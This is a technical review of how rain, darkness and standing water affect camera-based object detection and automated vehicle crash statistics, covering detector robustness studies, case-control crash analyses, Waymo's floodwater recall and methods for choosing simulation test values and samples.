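One study tested six detectors on 7,480 photographs from the KITTI driving dataset after adding simulated rain of up to 200 mm/h. At the highest rate, every detector lost at least 12% of its clear-weather score, and three lost 25% to 30%. These losses are modest for such extreme rain, but the simulation leaves out wet roads, splashes and drops on the lens.

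The *Rain rendering* paper extended this work to nuScenes and compared the results with real rain. With synthetic rain of 200 mm/h, the mAP of the detector YOLOv2 fell from 34.6% to 20.4%, a relative loss of 41%. On real rainy images, it fell from 32.5% to 16.3%, a relative loss of 50%, even though the images showed no visible falling rain. Drops on the lens, gloomy light and wet roads therefore seem to cause much of the loss, as expected from the optics. The real-rain test used only 609 images from 15 scenes, and another table in the paper gives the scores for this test as 24.7% and 11.1%.

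The paper also trained a network to make dry photographs look wet. People surveyed rated the realism of the results at 0.68 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.44 for the simulated streaks and 0.77 for real photographs. When the researchers combined the wet look with streaks for 100 mm/h, YOLOv2's mAP fell to 7.5%. That figure doesn't measure the effect of real rain at 100 mm/h, because the network offers no control over the amount of rain and the rate applies only to the streaks.

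Corruption benchmarks apply the same approach to three-dimensional detection. The nuScenes-C benchmark alters the nuScenes validation data with 27 corruptions, including weather, sensor faults and motion, at five severities each, according to *DepthFusion* (2025). *UniDA3D* (2026) made synthetic night, haze and rain versions of nuScenes, with 6,019 validation samples in each. Every version contains the same objects, which removes the main problem with comparing real day and night scenes. The results still depend on how realistic the synthetic weather is, and a severity level of 3 in nuScenes-C doesn't correspond to any particular rainfall.

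### Information lost at the sensor and missing training examples

A detector may miss an object in the dark because the image no longer contains enough information or because it has seen too few night images in training. Retraining can help to separate these causes. If $A_{\text{good}}$ is the accuracy in good conditions, $A_{\text{bad}}$ the accuracy in bad ones and $A_{\text{retrained}}$ the accuracy in bad ones after training on similar data, the share of the gap that closes is

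$$\frac{A_{\text{retrained}} - A_{\text{bad}}}{A_{\text{good}} - A_{\text{bad}}}.$$

This part of the gap was due to training, because the test images are the same before and after. The rest is an upper estimate of the loss due to the sensor, since more or better training might narrow the gap further. The table applies the formula to the studies described above.

| Detector and condition | Good conditions | Bad, before retraining | Bad, after retraining | Gap closed |
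|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deformable DETR, night | 63.9% | 43.0% | 49.8% | 33% |
| YOLOv11, night | 59.2% | 49.8% | 50.5% | 7% |
| YOLOv2, synthetic rain of 200 mm/h | 34.6% | 20.4% | 31.0% | 75% |
| YOLOv2, real rain | 32.5% | 16.3% | 19.7% | 21% |

The synthetic-rain result is the clearest because the dry and wet images differ only in the rain. Images with 200 mm/h of synthetic rain still contained most of the information needed for detection, and YOLOv2 could use it after training on rain of up to 100 mm/h. The real-rain figure is much lower, but that detector had also trained only on synthetic streaks, which lack drops on the lens and wet roads. Training on real rain might have recovered more of the lost accuracy.

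Both detectors had a large remainder at night, but it can't all be attributed to lost light. The night images may have contained harder objects, as the lidar scores from nuScenes suggest. If the night scenes were instead easier, the remainder would understate what the camera lost.

Training data also affects detection in daylight. YOLOv11 trained only on night images scored 47.1% on daytime images, 12 points below the version trained on daytime images. Darkness does not degrade daytime images, so most of that difference must come from training.

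Gains from retraining also need to be compared across weather conditions. In *Robust Onion*, Pathak, Karuppasamy and colleagues (2026) trained a general-purpose detector, GLIP-T, on BDD100K. Its average precision rose from 41.7% to 71.0% in rain and from 43.4% to 71.3% under partly cloudy skies, so only about 1.4 of the 29.3 points gained in rain are specific to rain. On rainy images from another dataset, DAWN, its score fell from 40.5% to 36.4% after retraining. The detector had mainly learned to handle BDD100K's images rather than rain in general.

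BDD100K's rain also seems fairly mild, judging by the scores after training. In its validation set, 39% of the rainy images were taken at night, compared with under 1% of the partly cloudy ones. If Pathak and colleagues tested on that set, rain and darkness together lowered the retrained detector's score by only 0.3 points relative to partly cloudy weather.

### From missed objects to driving failures

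None of these studies links its detection scores to collisions or infractions. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that research on detection in bad weather usually reports average precision, which covers every confidence threshold, rather than results at a threshold that a deployed system would use. A pedestrian detected with a confidence of 0.2 can raise average precision, but a car that ignores detections below 0.3 won't react to that pedestrian.

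Changing the threshold with the weather may not help much. In Becker and colleagues' study, doing so raised F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall, by at most 0.014 across all vehicles. For the vehicles that looked largest on clear nights, it raised F1 by about 0.03.

Average precision also gives every object in a class equal weight, whether or not it is in the car's way. In BDD100K's city images, about 70% of the labelled vehicles are less than 32 pixels tall at the size the detector receives. In rain, a detector could miss many distant cars and score much lower without becoming more likely to hit the car in front. It could also keep a high score while missing the few pedestrians who step into the road.

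Whether the misses persist matters too. If a detector misses a pedestrian in 30% of images and each miss is independent, the chance of missing the pedestrian in ten images in a row is

$$0.3^{10} \approx 0.000006.$$

At 30 images a second, ten images cover a third of a second of driving. If the misses come from a drop on the windscreen that hides the pedestrian in every image, the chance of ten misses in a row could be close to 30%. Drops on the glass and poor light are therefore likely to be more dangerous than streaks of falling rain, even at the same average precision.

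A detection scored as correct can also be too inaccurate to act on. On nuScenes, a detection 3 metres from the object's true position counts as correct at the 4-metre limit, but a car relying on it may stop 3 metres too late. In AAA's wet runs, the Toyota RAV4 hit the dummy car after detecting it, and a detection score would probably not have shown that failure.

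## Crashes, recalls and service suspensions of deployed vehicles

US companies have to report many of the crashes involving robotaxis and cars with driver assistance. The reports record the light and weather at the time of each crash. They don't include how many miles the vehicles drove in those conditions, so they can show what share of crashes happened in rain or at dusk, but not the crash rate.

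### Crashes in California matched by place and time

Abdel-Aty and Ding (2024), in *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents*, matched each of 548 crashes of ADS vehicles in California with five crashes of human-driven vehicles from a state database. The matched crashes happened at the same place or a similar one within five miles, on the same type of road, at the same time of day and on the same day of the week.

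A regression model then compared each ADS crash with its five matches and produced an odds ratio for each characteristic, such as rain. A ratio above 1 means the characteristic is more common among the ADS crashes than among the matched human ones, after adjusting for the other characteristics. The odds ratio was 5.25 for dawn or dusk (95% interval 2.55 to 10.79) and 0.335 for rain (95% interval 0.195 to 0.577).

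According to the paper's abstract, ADS accidents happen more often than accidents of human-driven vehicles at dawn or dusk. The car website Motor1 went further in *Big Surprise*, reporting that vehicles with automated systems had five times as many crashes at sunrise or sunset. But the paper's full data contain about 73 dawn or dusk crashes of automated and assisted vehicles and about 1,700 of human-driven vehicles. The figure of 5.25 is not a ratio of crash counts or crash rates.

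### What the odds ratio compares

The study includes only crashes, for both the ADS cases and the human-driven controls. Its model can't estimate how likely a vehicle is to crash, because it has no data on drives that ended safely. It can only compare the make-up of the two sets of crashes.

Let $\lambda$ be the number of crashes per mile and $m$ the number of miles, with subscripts $A$ for ADS vehicles and $H$ for human drivers. If $d$ stands for dawn or dusk and $o$ for all other light, a simple odds ratio is

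$$\text{OR} = \frac{\lambda_A(d)/\lambda_A(o)}{\lambda_H(d)/\lambda_H(o)} \times \frac{m_A(d)/m_A(o)}{m_H(d)/m_H(o)}.$$

The first fraction compares how much dusk raises each group's crash rate. The second compares how much of its driving each group does at dusk. The formula leaves out the matching and the model's other variables, but these do not make the result a risk per mile.

If both groups do the same fraction of their driving at dusk, the second fraction is 1, and the invented crash rates below give an odds ratio of 5.25.

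| Crashes per million miles | Human drivers | ADS vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Other light | 4 | 0.5 |
| Dawn or dusk | 5 | 3.3 |

Dusk multiplies the ADS crash rate by about 6.6 and the human rate by 1.25, but ADS vehicles still crash a third less often than human drivers at dusk. ADS vehicles are therefore the safer choice for passengers in either light, though engineers would still want to know why their crash rate rises so steeply.

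Abdel-Aty and Ding acknowledge that they cannot compare the two groups' crashes directly because the groups differ so much in number of vehicles and amount of driving.

### A result that reverses the raw shares

The study's supplementary tables give the share of crashes with each characteristic. The unadjusted odds ratios below are calculated from those shares, and the last column gives the model's results.

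| Characteristic | ADS crashes | Human crashes | Unadjusted odds ratio | Odds ratio from the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dawn or dusk | 2.6% | 4.9% | 0.51 | 5.25 |
| Rain | 2.9% | 5.2% | 0.55 | 0.335 |
| Turning | 10.8% | 10.5% | 1.03 | 1.99 |
| Entering a traffic lane | 9.0% | 3.0% | 3.2 | 0.267 |
| Running off the road | 1.8% | 1.7% | 1.07 | 0.021 |

Only 14 of the 548 ADS crashes happened at dawn or dusk, a smaller share than among the human-driven crashes, and the ratio of 5.25 rests on those 14. The unadjusted ratio is 0.51, with a 95% interval from about 0.30 to 0.87. Each analysis would be statistically significant on its own, but they point in opposite directions.

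Matching and adjustment often change an odds ratio, but a tenfold change that reverses its direction needs an explanation. The matched human crashes may have included very few at dawn or dusk. For a simple odds ratio to be 5.25, only about 14 of the 2,740 matched crashes (0.5%) would have happened at those times. At the rate for all human crashes in the data, about 134 would have.

The model's other variables, which include crash type and injury severity, could also have caused the reversal, because light may affect them too. If dusk makes human drivers run off the road more often, for example, the model can attribute those crashes to running off the road instead of to dusk. This shrinks the estimated effect of dusk on human drivers and makes the ADS vehicles look worse by comparison. The ratio for running off the road is very low even though the raw shares are almost equal, which suggests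 that something like this may have happened.

On its own, the figure of 5.25 is weak evidence that dusk is especially hard for ADS vehicles. A count of the 2,740 matched crashes by lighting condition would help settle the question.

The model's other finding of higher risk for ADS vehicles, an odds ratio of 1.99 for turning, also has little support. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compared driverless crashes reported to the US regulator, NHTSA, with a national sample of police-reported crashes. The share of crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path was 0.23 to 0.46 times as large among the driverless crashes as in the national sample. Jang used a language model to sort the crash reports into types but could not directly measure its accuracy for this type. The two studies also define turning crashes differently, so Jang doesn't treat the results as contradictory.

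### Matching by the clock

Matching on time of day makes the effect of dusk hard to estimate. Abdel-Aty and Ding matched the time of day and the day of the week but not the date, so much of the remaining difference in light comes from the season. Matching the date as well would have left almost no difference in light to study, because crashes at the same place, date and time happen in the same light.

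At 5 pm in San Francisco, it is dusk for about seven weeks, from mid-November to the end of December. For the rest of the year, it is daylight. If human crashes at that hour are spread evenly over the year, 13% of them happen at dusk. A company whose fleet is growing might do 25% of its year's driving in those seven weeks. Even if dusk has no effect on its vehicles, the odds ratio would be

$$\frac{0.25/0.75}{0.135/0.865} \approx 2.1.$$

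Autonomous test driving in California grew during the study, from 1.6 million miles in 2020 to 6 million in 2022, according to the supplement by Abdel-Aty and Ding. Growth within the year would raise the ratio but probably can't explain all of it.

The lighting labels may also differ between the two groups. Police officers usually record the light at a human crash, while companies report on their own vehicles, and they may disagree about when dusk ends. Only 14 ADS crashes were labeled as dusk, so relabeling five of them would lower the estimate by more than a third.

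A crash at dusk does not necessarily involve a failure of the ADS. The paper's wider data include 319 rear-end crashes between an ADS vehicle and a human-driven one, and in 252 of them the human driver hit the ADS vehicle. Some of those drivers may have failed to see it in poor light. In other crashes, a person was driving the ADS vehicle, as in 72% of those where it ran into the back of another vehicle. The paper's description of its matching does not mention removing crashes that happened under manual control.

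Abdel-Aty and Ding suggest that changing light, shadows and reflections may interfere with the sensors at dusk. The crash records contain no sensor data for testing this.

### Rain and the fleets that avoid it

In the paper's full dataset, 11% of autonomous vehicle crashes happened in rain, compared with 5% of crashes of human-driven vehicles. Nearly half of those autonomous vehicles had only driver assistance, which may explain why the 11% figure seems to contradict the model's low odds ratio for rain. The paper gives the difference between driver assistance and ADS vehicles in the share of crashes in rain as 13.65%. If that means percentage points, the shares were about 18% for driver assistance and about 5% for ADS.

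Location could explain much of that gap. The driver assistance reports come from a federal database that covers the whole country, whereas the human crashes are all from California, which is drier than most states. Drivers may also use driver assistance more on long motorway trips, whatever the weather. The 2.9% share for the 548 California ADS crashes is a fairer comparison and agrees in direction with the model.

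It still doesn't show that ADS vehicles handle rain well. Companies can keep their vehicles off the road in bad weather, and some permits require it. Suppose human drivers do 6% of their driving in rain and an ADS fleet does 2%. If rain raises both groups' crash rates equally, the odds ratio is

$$\frac{0.02/0.98}{0.06/0.94} \approx 0.32,$$

which is almost the same as the published value. Avoiding rain could therefore explain the whole result.

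The supplement also charts accident rates by weather, using each road's average daily traffic. This figure is an annual average, so it doesn't measure how much people drove in rain, and it doesn't separate ADS vehicles from other traffic.

### Minor crashes that human drivers do not report

California requires companies that test autonomous vehicles to report every crash with any injury or damage, however slight. Human drivers leave many minor crashes unreported, so their crash rates are hard to compare with those of autonomous vehicles. The supplement by Abdel-Aty and Ding lists 150 autonomous vehicle crashes in 6 million miles in 2022, or about 25 per million miles. For human drivers, it lists about 187,000 crashes in 351 billion miles in 2019, or 0.53 per million. (The table itself gives 0.05, ten times too low.) The autonomous rate is 47 times as high at least partly because the human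 figure covers only crashes that caused injury or death.

In *Rise of the machines*, a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) reviewed federal reports of 736 crashes of Level 4 vehicles, which include robotaxis, from 2021 to 2024. To make these comparable with crashes reported to the police, they judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one. They classed only 22% as reportable or possibly reportable.

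The proportion rose with the speed limit, from 18% where the limit was 25 mph or less to 29% at 30 to 45 mph and 44% above that. If traffic is slower in daytime congestion than late in the evening, including the minor crashes will add mostly daytime ones to the ADS data and lower the share at dusk, even if the vehicles' performance at dusk hasn't changed. In June 2025, NHTSA raised its reporting thresholds closer to those for police reports, so a drop in reported wet-weather crashes after that date could come from the new rules.

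Reporting rules alone can produce a ratio larger than 5.25. In one of Jang's comparisons, the share of crashes that involved backing was 10.3 times as high for driverless vehicles as for human drivers. That comparison counted crashes in which any vehicle was towed. But companies tow even slightly damaged robotaxis, because the vehicles can't resume driving by themselves. When Jang counted only crashes in which the other vehicle was towed, no backing crashes remained in the driverless group.

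### Crash rates per mile in the dark and at dusk

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, publishes its driverless mileage, so researchers can calculate its crash rates. The IIHS study summary *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* reports 64 police-reportable crashes in about 50 million driverless miles. That is 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas, according to Smart Cities Dive. These rates combine all weather and light conditions.

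TechSpot reported that a higher share of Waymo's crashes than of human drivers' crashes happened in the dark. One would expect this even if Waymo's vehicles drove equally well by day and night, because their proportion of overnight miles is four times that of the average human driver, according to Waymo (2026). TechSpot described the higher share as unexpected for vehicles whose sensors don't all need visible light.

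Teoh and colleagues could not calculate separate crash rates for day and night because their human mileage data had no times of day. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues filled that gap with a new source of mileage data in *Do time of day and day of week matter*. In its summary of the work, which covers 127 million miles, Waymo reports that its vehicles had a lower crash rate than human drivers in every time window.

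This is useful evidence about night driving, although it comes from the company itself. It says less about dusk, because a time window mixes different kinds of light. Suppose robotaxis crash at 30% of the human rate in ordinary conditions but at five times the human rate at dusk. If a three-hour evening window includes half an hour of dusk on half the days of the year, dusk makes up one twelfth of the driving in it. Assuming that the human rate is the same throughout, the robotaxis' average is

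$$\frac{11}{12}\times 0.3 + \frac{1}{12}\times 5 \approx 0.69$$

times the human rate. The window would show a 31% reduction and hide a serious problem at dusk. A smaller reduction in the evening than at midday would be a warning sign, but it would not be enough to identify dusk as the cause.

Waymo has now driven enough miles to test directly whether its crash rate rises at dusk. The 64 crashes in the IIHS study would include only about three at dusk if the share matched California's human data. But by June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Dawn and dusk together last about an hour a day, or 4% of the time, so if Waymo's driving is spread evenly over the day, about 11 million of those miles were at dawn or dusk. At the IIHS study's overall rate, those 11 million miles would have produced about 14 reportable crashes. The 95% interval for the dusk rate would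 then be about 0.7 to 2.2 per million miles, which is narrow enough to detect a fivefold rise.

To compare Waymo's crash rates with those of human drivers at dusk and in heavy rain, researchers would need Waymo to publish its miles by sun altitude and rainfall, and would need similar figures for human drivers. In *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo recommend that developers release more detailed mileage and crash data, and they list weather as one way to divide the results. A company could calculate the sun's altitude from a log of where and when each vehicle drove, and add rainfall from weather radar.

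Crash rates also depend on where the miles are driven. When one ADS fleet expanded across San Francisco as a commercial service, it moved into areas with more crashes. Scanlon and colleagues cite an estimate that human drivers with the same driving pattern would have crashed over 30% more often than the county average. If a fleet drives mostly in the busy city centre at dusk and in the suburbs at noon, its crash rate will be higher at dusk even if the light has no effect.

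### Comparing light conditions without mileage

Quasi-induced exposure estimates crash risk without mileage data. It assumes that a vehicle on the road twice as much will be struck from behind by other drivers about twice as often, so the number of times it is struck can stand in for its mileage.

Jang applied the method to driverless vehicles. In fairly serious rear-end crashes, the ADS vehicle struck another vehicle 0.121 times for every time it was struck (95% interval 0.05 to 0.23). For human drivers the ratio is 1. Jang didn't break the result down by light or weather, but a researcher could calculate the ratio for dusk and for daylight. A higher ratio at dusk would suggest that dusk affects the ADS vehicle's driving.

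The comparison would be weaker at dusk and in rain, because the human drivers behind the ADS vehicle also see less and need longer to stop, so they may hit it more often per mile. If the ADS vehicle's own errors rose by the same proportion, the ratio would not show the increase. In *Building Scientific Consensus*, Scanlon and colleagues doubt that the method suits ADS vehicles, since an ADS controls the whole drive and can change how often others hit it. The IIHS study supports their doubt, as Waymo's rate of being rear-ended was 40% lower than that of human drivers.

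### Floodwater in San Antonio

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo vehicle drove into a flooded road in San Antonio, Texas. Nobody was hurt. San Antonio's airport recorded 4.42 inches (112 mm) of rain that day, and two flash flood warnings were in effect in the area, according to FOX Weather's *Waymo recalls more than 3,500 self-driving cars*.

Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles with the fifth and sixth generations of its driving system. According to the recall report, quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars*, the software "may allow the vehicle to slow and then drive into standing water" on faster roads. The recall covered every vehicle with the affected software, whether or not it had entered floodwater.

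The slowing suggests that the system had detected something ahead. It then either made the wrong decision or underestimated the water's depth. A camera or lidar can detect the surface of muddy water without measuring its depth, and a flooded road can look much like a wet one. A vehicle that stops on a fast road may be hit from behind, so stopping for every puddle would also be dangerous. The published descriptions don't cover how the software balanced these risks.

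Rainfall alone would have been a poor warning of this hazard. Spread evenly over 24 hours, 112 mm of rain is 4.7 mm/h, which is only moderate rain in the classes of PAS 1883. If it all fell in two hours, the rate was 56 mm/h, which is violent rain. The depth of water on a road also depends on the slope, the drains and the area from which water flows towards the lowest point. Suppose a dip collects half the rain that falls on an area twenty times its own size, and none of it drains away. The average depth of the water is then

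$$0.5 \times 20 \times 0.112 \text{ m} \approx 1.1 \text{ m}.$$

A dip in the road can hold standing water while a sloped road a few streets away might have almost none after the same rain. The water in the dip can remain for hours after the rain stops, when a rain gauge reads zero and the cameras have a clear view.

A simulation that varied only precipitation would therefore not have revealed the failure. A tester would need to place deep water on the route and check whether the vehicle stops or turns around.

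All the affected vehicles received an interim update, and Waymo was still working on the full repair when the recall became public. It had also tightened its rules for operating in intense rain and limited access to areas where flash floods might occur. These limits narrow the ODD and depend on forecasts and flood maps as well as the vehicle's sensors.

### Suspended service and missing wet miles

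Waymo suspended operations in Atlanta after floods caused problems for its robotaxis, according to a Claims Journal headline. It also suspended driverless service in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 November 2026 because of heavy rain and local flooding, as CBS News reported in *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding*.

Suspending service is a sensible precaution, but it affects the crash statistics. A parked fleet has no crashes and drives no miles in the worst weather, so its record in "rain" comes mostly from lighter rain. Human drivers include people who set out in the storm. Suppose robotaxis and human drivers both crash 4 times per million miles in light rain and 12 times in heavy rain. If human drivers do a fifth of their wet driving in heavy rain and the robotaxis do none, the human rate in rain is

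$$0.8 \times 4 + 0.2 \times 12 = 5.6$$

per million miles, compared with 4 for the robotaxis. The robotaxis look 29% safer in rain, although they are no safer at either intensity. Companies could avoid this problem by reporting crashes and miles for each class of rainfall, together with the hours for which they suspended service.

The San Antonio incident would also barely change crash rates, because it involved one empty car in floodwater and Waymo was providing over half a million trips a week at the time of the recall. The recall is still strong evidence, because it identifies a specific weakness in the software and the condition that exposed it. In ISO 21448's terms, deep standing water on a fast road is an established triggering condition for these vehicles. Nobody has established dusk as one, even with hundreds of crashes to study.

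### Tesla crashes in reduced visibility

In October 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation of Tesla's "Full Self-Driving", a driver-assistance system, after four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust with the system in use. In one of them, the car hit and killed a pedestrian. The agency wanted to assess whether the system could detect reduced visibility and respond appropriately. The investigation covered about 2.4 million vehicles.

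Without mileage figures, four crashes can't show whether glare raises the crash rate, and there may have been others in such conditions. Investigators can still learn how the system failed from what the cameras recorded, when the system warned the driver and whether the car slowed down. If the system did not recognise that glare had blinded its cameras, the driver may have had no warning until it was too late to brake. If it warned the driver in good time but did not slow down, the weakness was in its response, which may have been the case in San Antonio.

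## Choosing the range and spacing of test values

None of the simulation searches described above put deep standing water on the road, so none could have found the weakness behind the San Antonio recall. What a search can find depends on the variables, limits and values that the tester chooses beforehand.

The choices below are for a hypothetical robotaxi service in London. Its ODD covers all hours, any traffic density, rain of up to 10 mm/h averaged over one minute, and standing water up to 5 cm deep.

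### Limits from the ODD and the local climate

The ODD restricts the search to scenarios that matter for the system, as *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* (2025) explains. Climate records then show which of those conditions occur in the area, and how often. The sun in London never rises above about 62 degrees, so with a test range of 0 to 90 degrees, as in *ANTI-CARLA*, nearly a third of the tests would use sun positions that never occur there.

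Rare weather still belongs in the range, because a fleet encounters it far more often than one car does. If a single car drives through a cloudburst once in ten years, a fleet of 1,000 cars will encounter about 100 a year. The rainfall records used to set the range need the same averaging period as the limit in the operational design domain (ODD), since hourly totals smooth out short downpours.

ISO 34502, a framework for evaluating the safety of automated driving systems on limited-access highways, requires testers to define ranges and combinations of values. ISO suggests several sources for the ranges, including traffic monitoring, accident and insurance data, maps and expert knowledge.

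### Tests past the ODD boundary

A vehicle that reaches the boundary of its ODD must either hand over to a person who is ready to drive or start a minimal risk manoeuvre, according to *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026). The manoeuvre brings the vehicle to a stable stop to reduce the risk of a crash. A robotaxi has no driver, so it has to recognise the boundary and stop by itself. Testing only inside the ODD doesn't show whether it can do this.

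The range must include the heaviest rain the vehicle could meet before it stops. Suppose rain starts suddenly and intensifies by 1 mm/h every second. If the vehicle needs 10 seconds to recognise that the rain has passed its limit of 10 mm/h and another 20 seconds to find a place and stop, it will stop in rain of 40 mm/h. If the limit applies to a one-minute average instead, the average reaches 10 mm/h only when the current rate is about 35 mm/h, so the vehicle stops in rain of about 65 mm/h.

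In these runs, the rain should cross the limit while the vehicle is driving. The runs also need their own pass criterion, because a vehicle that completes its route in a cloudburst has failed to respond to the limit. Testers should also count unnecessary stops at 8 to 10 mm/h, where the ODD still allows driving. The ODD of the system in *Identification and Classification of Human Performance related Challenges during Remote Driving* (2025) excludes rain, snow, ice and darkness, so for a system like this, every test in rain or at night is a boundary test.

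ISO 34505, which covers the generation of test cases, notes that scenarios at the ODD boundary are more critical for some ODD attributes, but that conditions inside the ODD can also cause risks. *Automated vehicles* (2026) lists local heavy rain, flooding and fog banks among the changes that can affect driving within the ODD. Some tests of safe stopping should therefore take place in permitted weather, for example at a flooded dip in the road an hour after the rain has ended.

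### Darkness, sun direction and standing water

Test values for the sun's altitude should extend down to at least −12 degrees, where the sky gives almost no light. The tests then cover all of dusk, from 0 to −6 degrees, and testers can compare dusk with night. In London the sun can sink to −62 degrees, but one value can represent everything below −12 because street and vehicle lamps provide nearly all the light there.

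Sun direction needs its own variable, since Beck and colleagues found that Openpilot braked earlier with a low sun ahead and overestimated distances with the sun behind it. The relevant measure is the angle between the sun and the car's heading, which changes at every bend. A tester can set this angle for one critical place on the route, such as a junction, and record it elsewhere. Some angles never occur on some streets. In London, the sun sets between roughly south-west and north-west, so a car driving due north never has the setting sun straight ahead.

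Standing water also needs its own variable, because it can remain after the rain stops. In CARLA, testers have to set puddles, surface wetness and tyre grip themselves. They have to check what each setting does, because a puddle that only changes the camera image can't test whether the vehicle recognises deep water.

The table gives a possible first set of values for the London service.

| Variable | Five values inside the ODD | Values past the boundary |
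|---|---|---|
| Rain, one-minute average | 0, 2, 5, 8 and 10 mm/h | 12, 30 and 65 mm/h |
| Sun altitude | 40°, 10°, 2°, −4° and −12° | None |
| Deepest standing water | 0, 1 mm, 1 cm, 3 cm and 5 cm | 10 and 40 cm |
| Traffic per km of lane | 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80 vehicles | None |

### Spacing the values

The best spacing depends on how the failure rate changes. If the rate never falls as rain gets heavier, the rate between two tested values must lie between the rates at those values. Testing between neighbouring values with failure rates of 5% and 6% would therefore reveal little, so the next test value belongs between neighbours with rates further apart, such as 8% and 35%.

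Suppose another system is allowed to drive in rain of up to 40 mm/h, and its failure rate jumps somewhere in that range. Locating the jump to within 2.5 mm/h takes 17 evenly spaced values. A tester who starts with both ends of the range and repeatedly halves the interval containing the jump needs only six. At 100 runs per value, the second method takes 600 runs instead of 1,700.

Halving the interval can fail if the failure rate rises and then falls. Dusk might be harder than both day and night, so a tester who started with only noon and midnight could miss the peak. It is safer to start with several sun altitudes, spaced by the amount of light. The light falls about tenfold as the sun drops from 62 to 10 degrees, but more than a hundredfold as it drops from 0 to −6 degrees. It also helps to test a value on each side of any known switch in the simulator, such as the altitude of 0.8 degrees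 at which CARLA's street lamps come on.

The number of runs limits how close together the values can usefully be. With 100 runs at each of two values and failure rates near 20%, the 95% interval for the difference is about ±11 percentage points. Measuring the difference to within 5 points takes about 500 runs at each value.

Wiesbrock (2026) argues in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* that testers should split the conditions into smaller classes until the failure rate is probably the same throughout each class. His main example is obstacle detection for trains. He admits that testers can hardly do this systematically with realistic resources, and recommends making the classes as fine as they can.

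Physical tests rarely allow such fine spacing. Weihmayr and colleagues used artificial rain of 16 and 98 mm/h, and Li and colleagues used 25 and 100 mm/h, as Xia and colleagues note. If a sensor's performance dropped sharply at 40 mm/h, either pair of tests would show the drop but not where it begins. The intensity of artificial rain also differs from the nominal setting. Testers can therefore use simulation to find the approximate threshold and a rain rig to check a few measured intensities around it.

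### Covering combinations

Four variables with five values each have 5⁴ = 625 combinations. At five minutes per test, running each combination once takes about 52 hours. Covering every pair of values takes at least 25 tests, because any two variables have 5 × 5 = 25 pairs and each test covers only one of them.

For these four variables, 25 tests are enough. Number each variable's values from 0 to 4 and run one test for every choice of $a$ and $b$ from 0 to 4, with the values

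$$a,\quad b,\quad a+b,\quad a+2b,$$

taking the remainder after division by 5 where a sum exceeds 4. Every pair of values then occurs exactly once. Adding $a+3b$ and $a+4b$ gives two more variables, such as sun direction and tyre grip, without any more tests. All the combinations of six variables would take 15,625 tests.

Pairwise testing can find gross failures in about two hours, but it can miss failures that require three particular values at once. If a vehicle fails only with 8 mm/h of rain, a sun at 2 degrees and dense traffic, the 25 tests have a one-in-five chance of including that combination. ISO 34502 gives special consideration to such cases because several mild factors can combine into a severe one. Pairwise testing also tests each pair only once, so if a vehicle fails in 40% of runs with a certain pair of values, the test has a 60% chance of missing the problem.

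Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, propose a stricter standard for aircraft systems:

1. Merge closely related variables, such as the type and intensity of precipitation, if this does not hide differences that matter for safety.
2. Remove combinations that are impossible or cannot be dangerous.
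3. Divide each range into bins, with narrower bins where a variable has more influence on safety.
4. Run at least one test in every remaining combination of bins.

They tried it on a system that helps aircraft avoid mid-air collisions. The second step reduced the number of combinations from 192,000 to 76,416. Their existing simulation data had 1.97 million rows but covered only 2,001 of the remaining combinations, or 2.6%. They had not designed those simulations for coverage, and a large amount of ordinary driving data could leave similar gaps.

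The method keeps any combination whose relevance is uncertain, and it removes an unlikely but possible one only if the certification authority agrees. Heavy rain under a clear sky would normally stay in, since it occasionally happens. Stefani and colleagues also stress that a test in every bin shows only that each bin was tested; the system may still fail under other conditions in the same bin.

### Uniform, exposure-weighted and failure-seeking samples

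ISO 34505 distinguishes between tests meant to provide evidence, for example of safety, and tests meant to find failures. These goals require different samples. A uniform sample spreads tests evenly over the test space, an exposure-weighted sample matches the mix of conditions on the road, and a failure-seeking sample concentrates on conditions where earlier tests failed.

The table compares the samplers on the invented system used earlier, which fails in 40% of wet-dusk runs and 10% of other runs. Each sample has 400 runs. Wet dusk makes up 25% of the test space and 1% of road driving, and the failure-seeking sampler puts 60% of its runs there.

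| Sample | Runs in wet dusk | Failures found | Interval for wet-dusk rate | Interval for road rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 100 | 70 | ±10 points | ±3.4 points |
| Exposure-weighted | 4 | 41 | Too few runs | ±3.0 points |
| Failure-seeking | 240 | 112 | ±6 points | ±4.6 points |

The exposure-weighted sample gives the most precise estimate for the road as a whole but almost no information about wet dusk. The failure-seeking sample finds the most failures, but its interval of ±6 points is valid only if its runs are spread evenly within wet dusk, which an adaptive sampler does not ensure. The uniform sample is nearly as precise for the road as the exposure-weighted one and also measures the failure rate in wet dusk, so it is the best choice if a tester can run only one.

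### Reweighting by exposure

The estimates for the road in the last column require reweighting, except in the exposure-weighted sample. The tester calculates the failure rate in each condition $c$ and multiplies it by $e(c)$, the fraction of driving that takes place in that condition:

$$P_{\text{road}} = \sum_c e(c)\,\frac{F_c}{N_c}.$$

The failure-seeking sample has 112 failures in 400 runs, a raw failure rate of 28%. Reweighting gives

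$$0.01 \times \frac{96}{240} + 0.99 \times \frac{16}{160} = 0.103,$$

or 10.3%, which is the correct rate for this system. The price is the wider interval, because the sampler spent 60% of its runs on 1% of the driving.

Wiesbrock gives the example of a program that correctly recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs in photographs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs measures an accuracy of 94%, while one who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs measures 86%. Both sets of results give 90.7% when weighted by the ratio of dogs to cats in Germany, about 3 to 4.

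Reweighting can't account for a condition in which the system was never tested, however common that condition is on the road, because there is no failure rate to multiply. If the failure rate varies within a condition and the tests there are unevenly spread, the tester must also divide the condition further.

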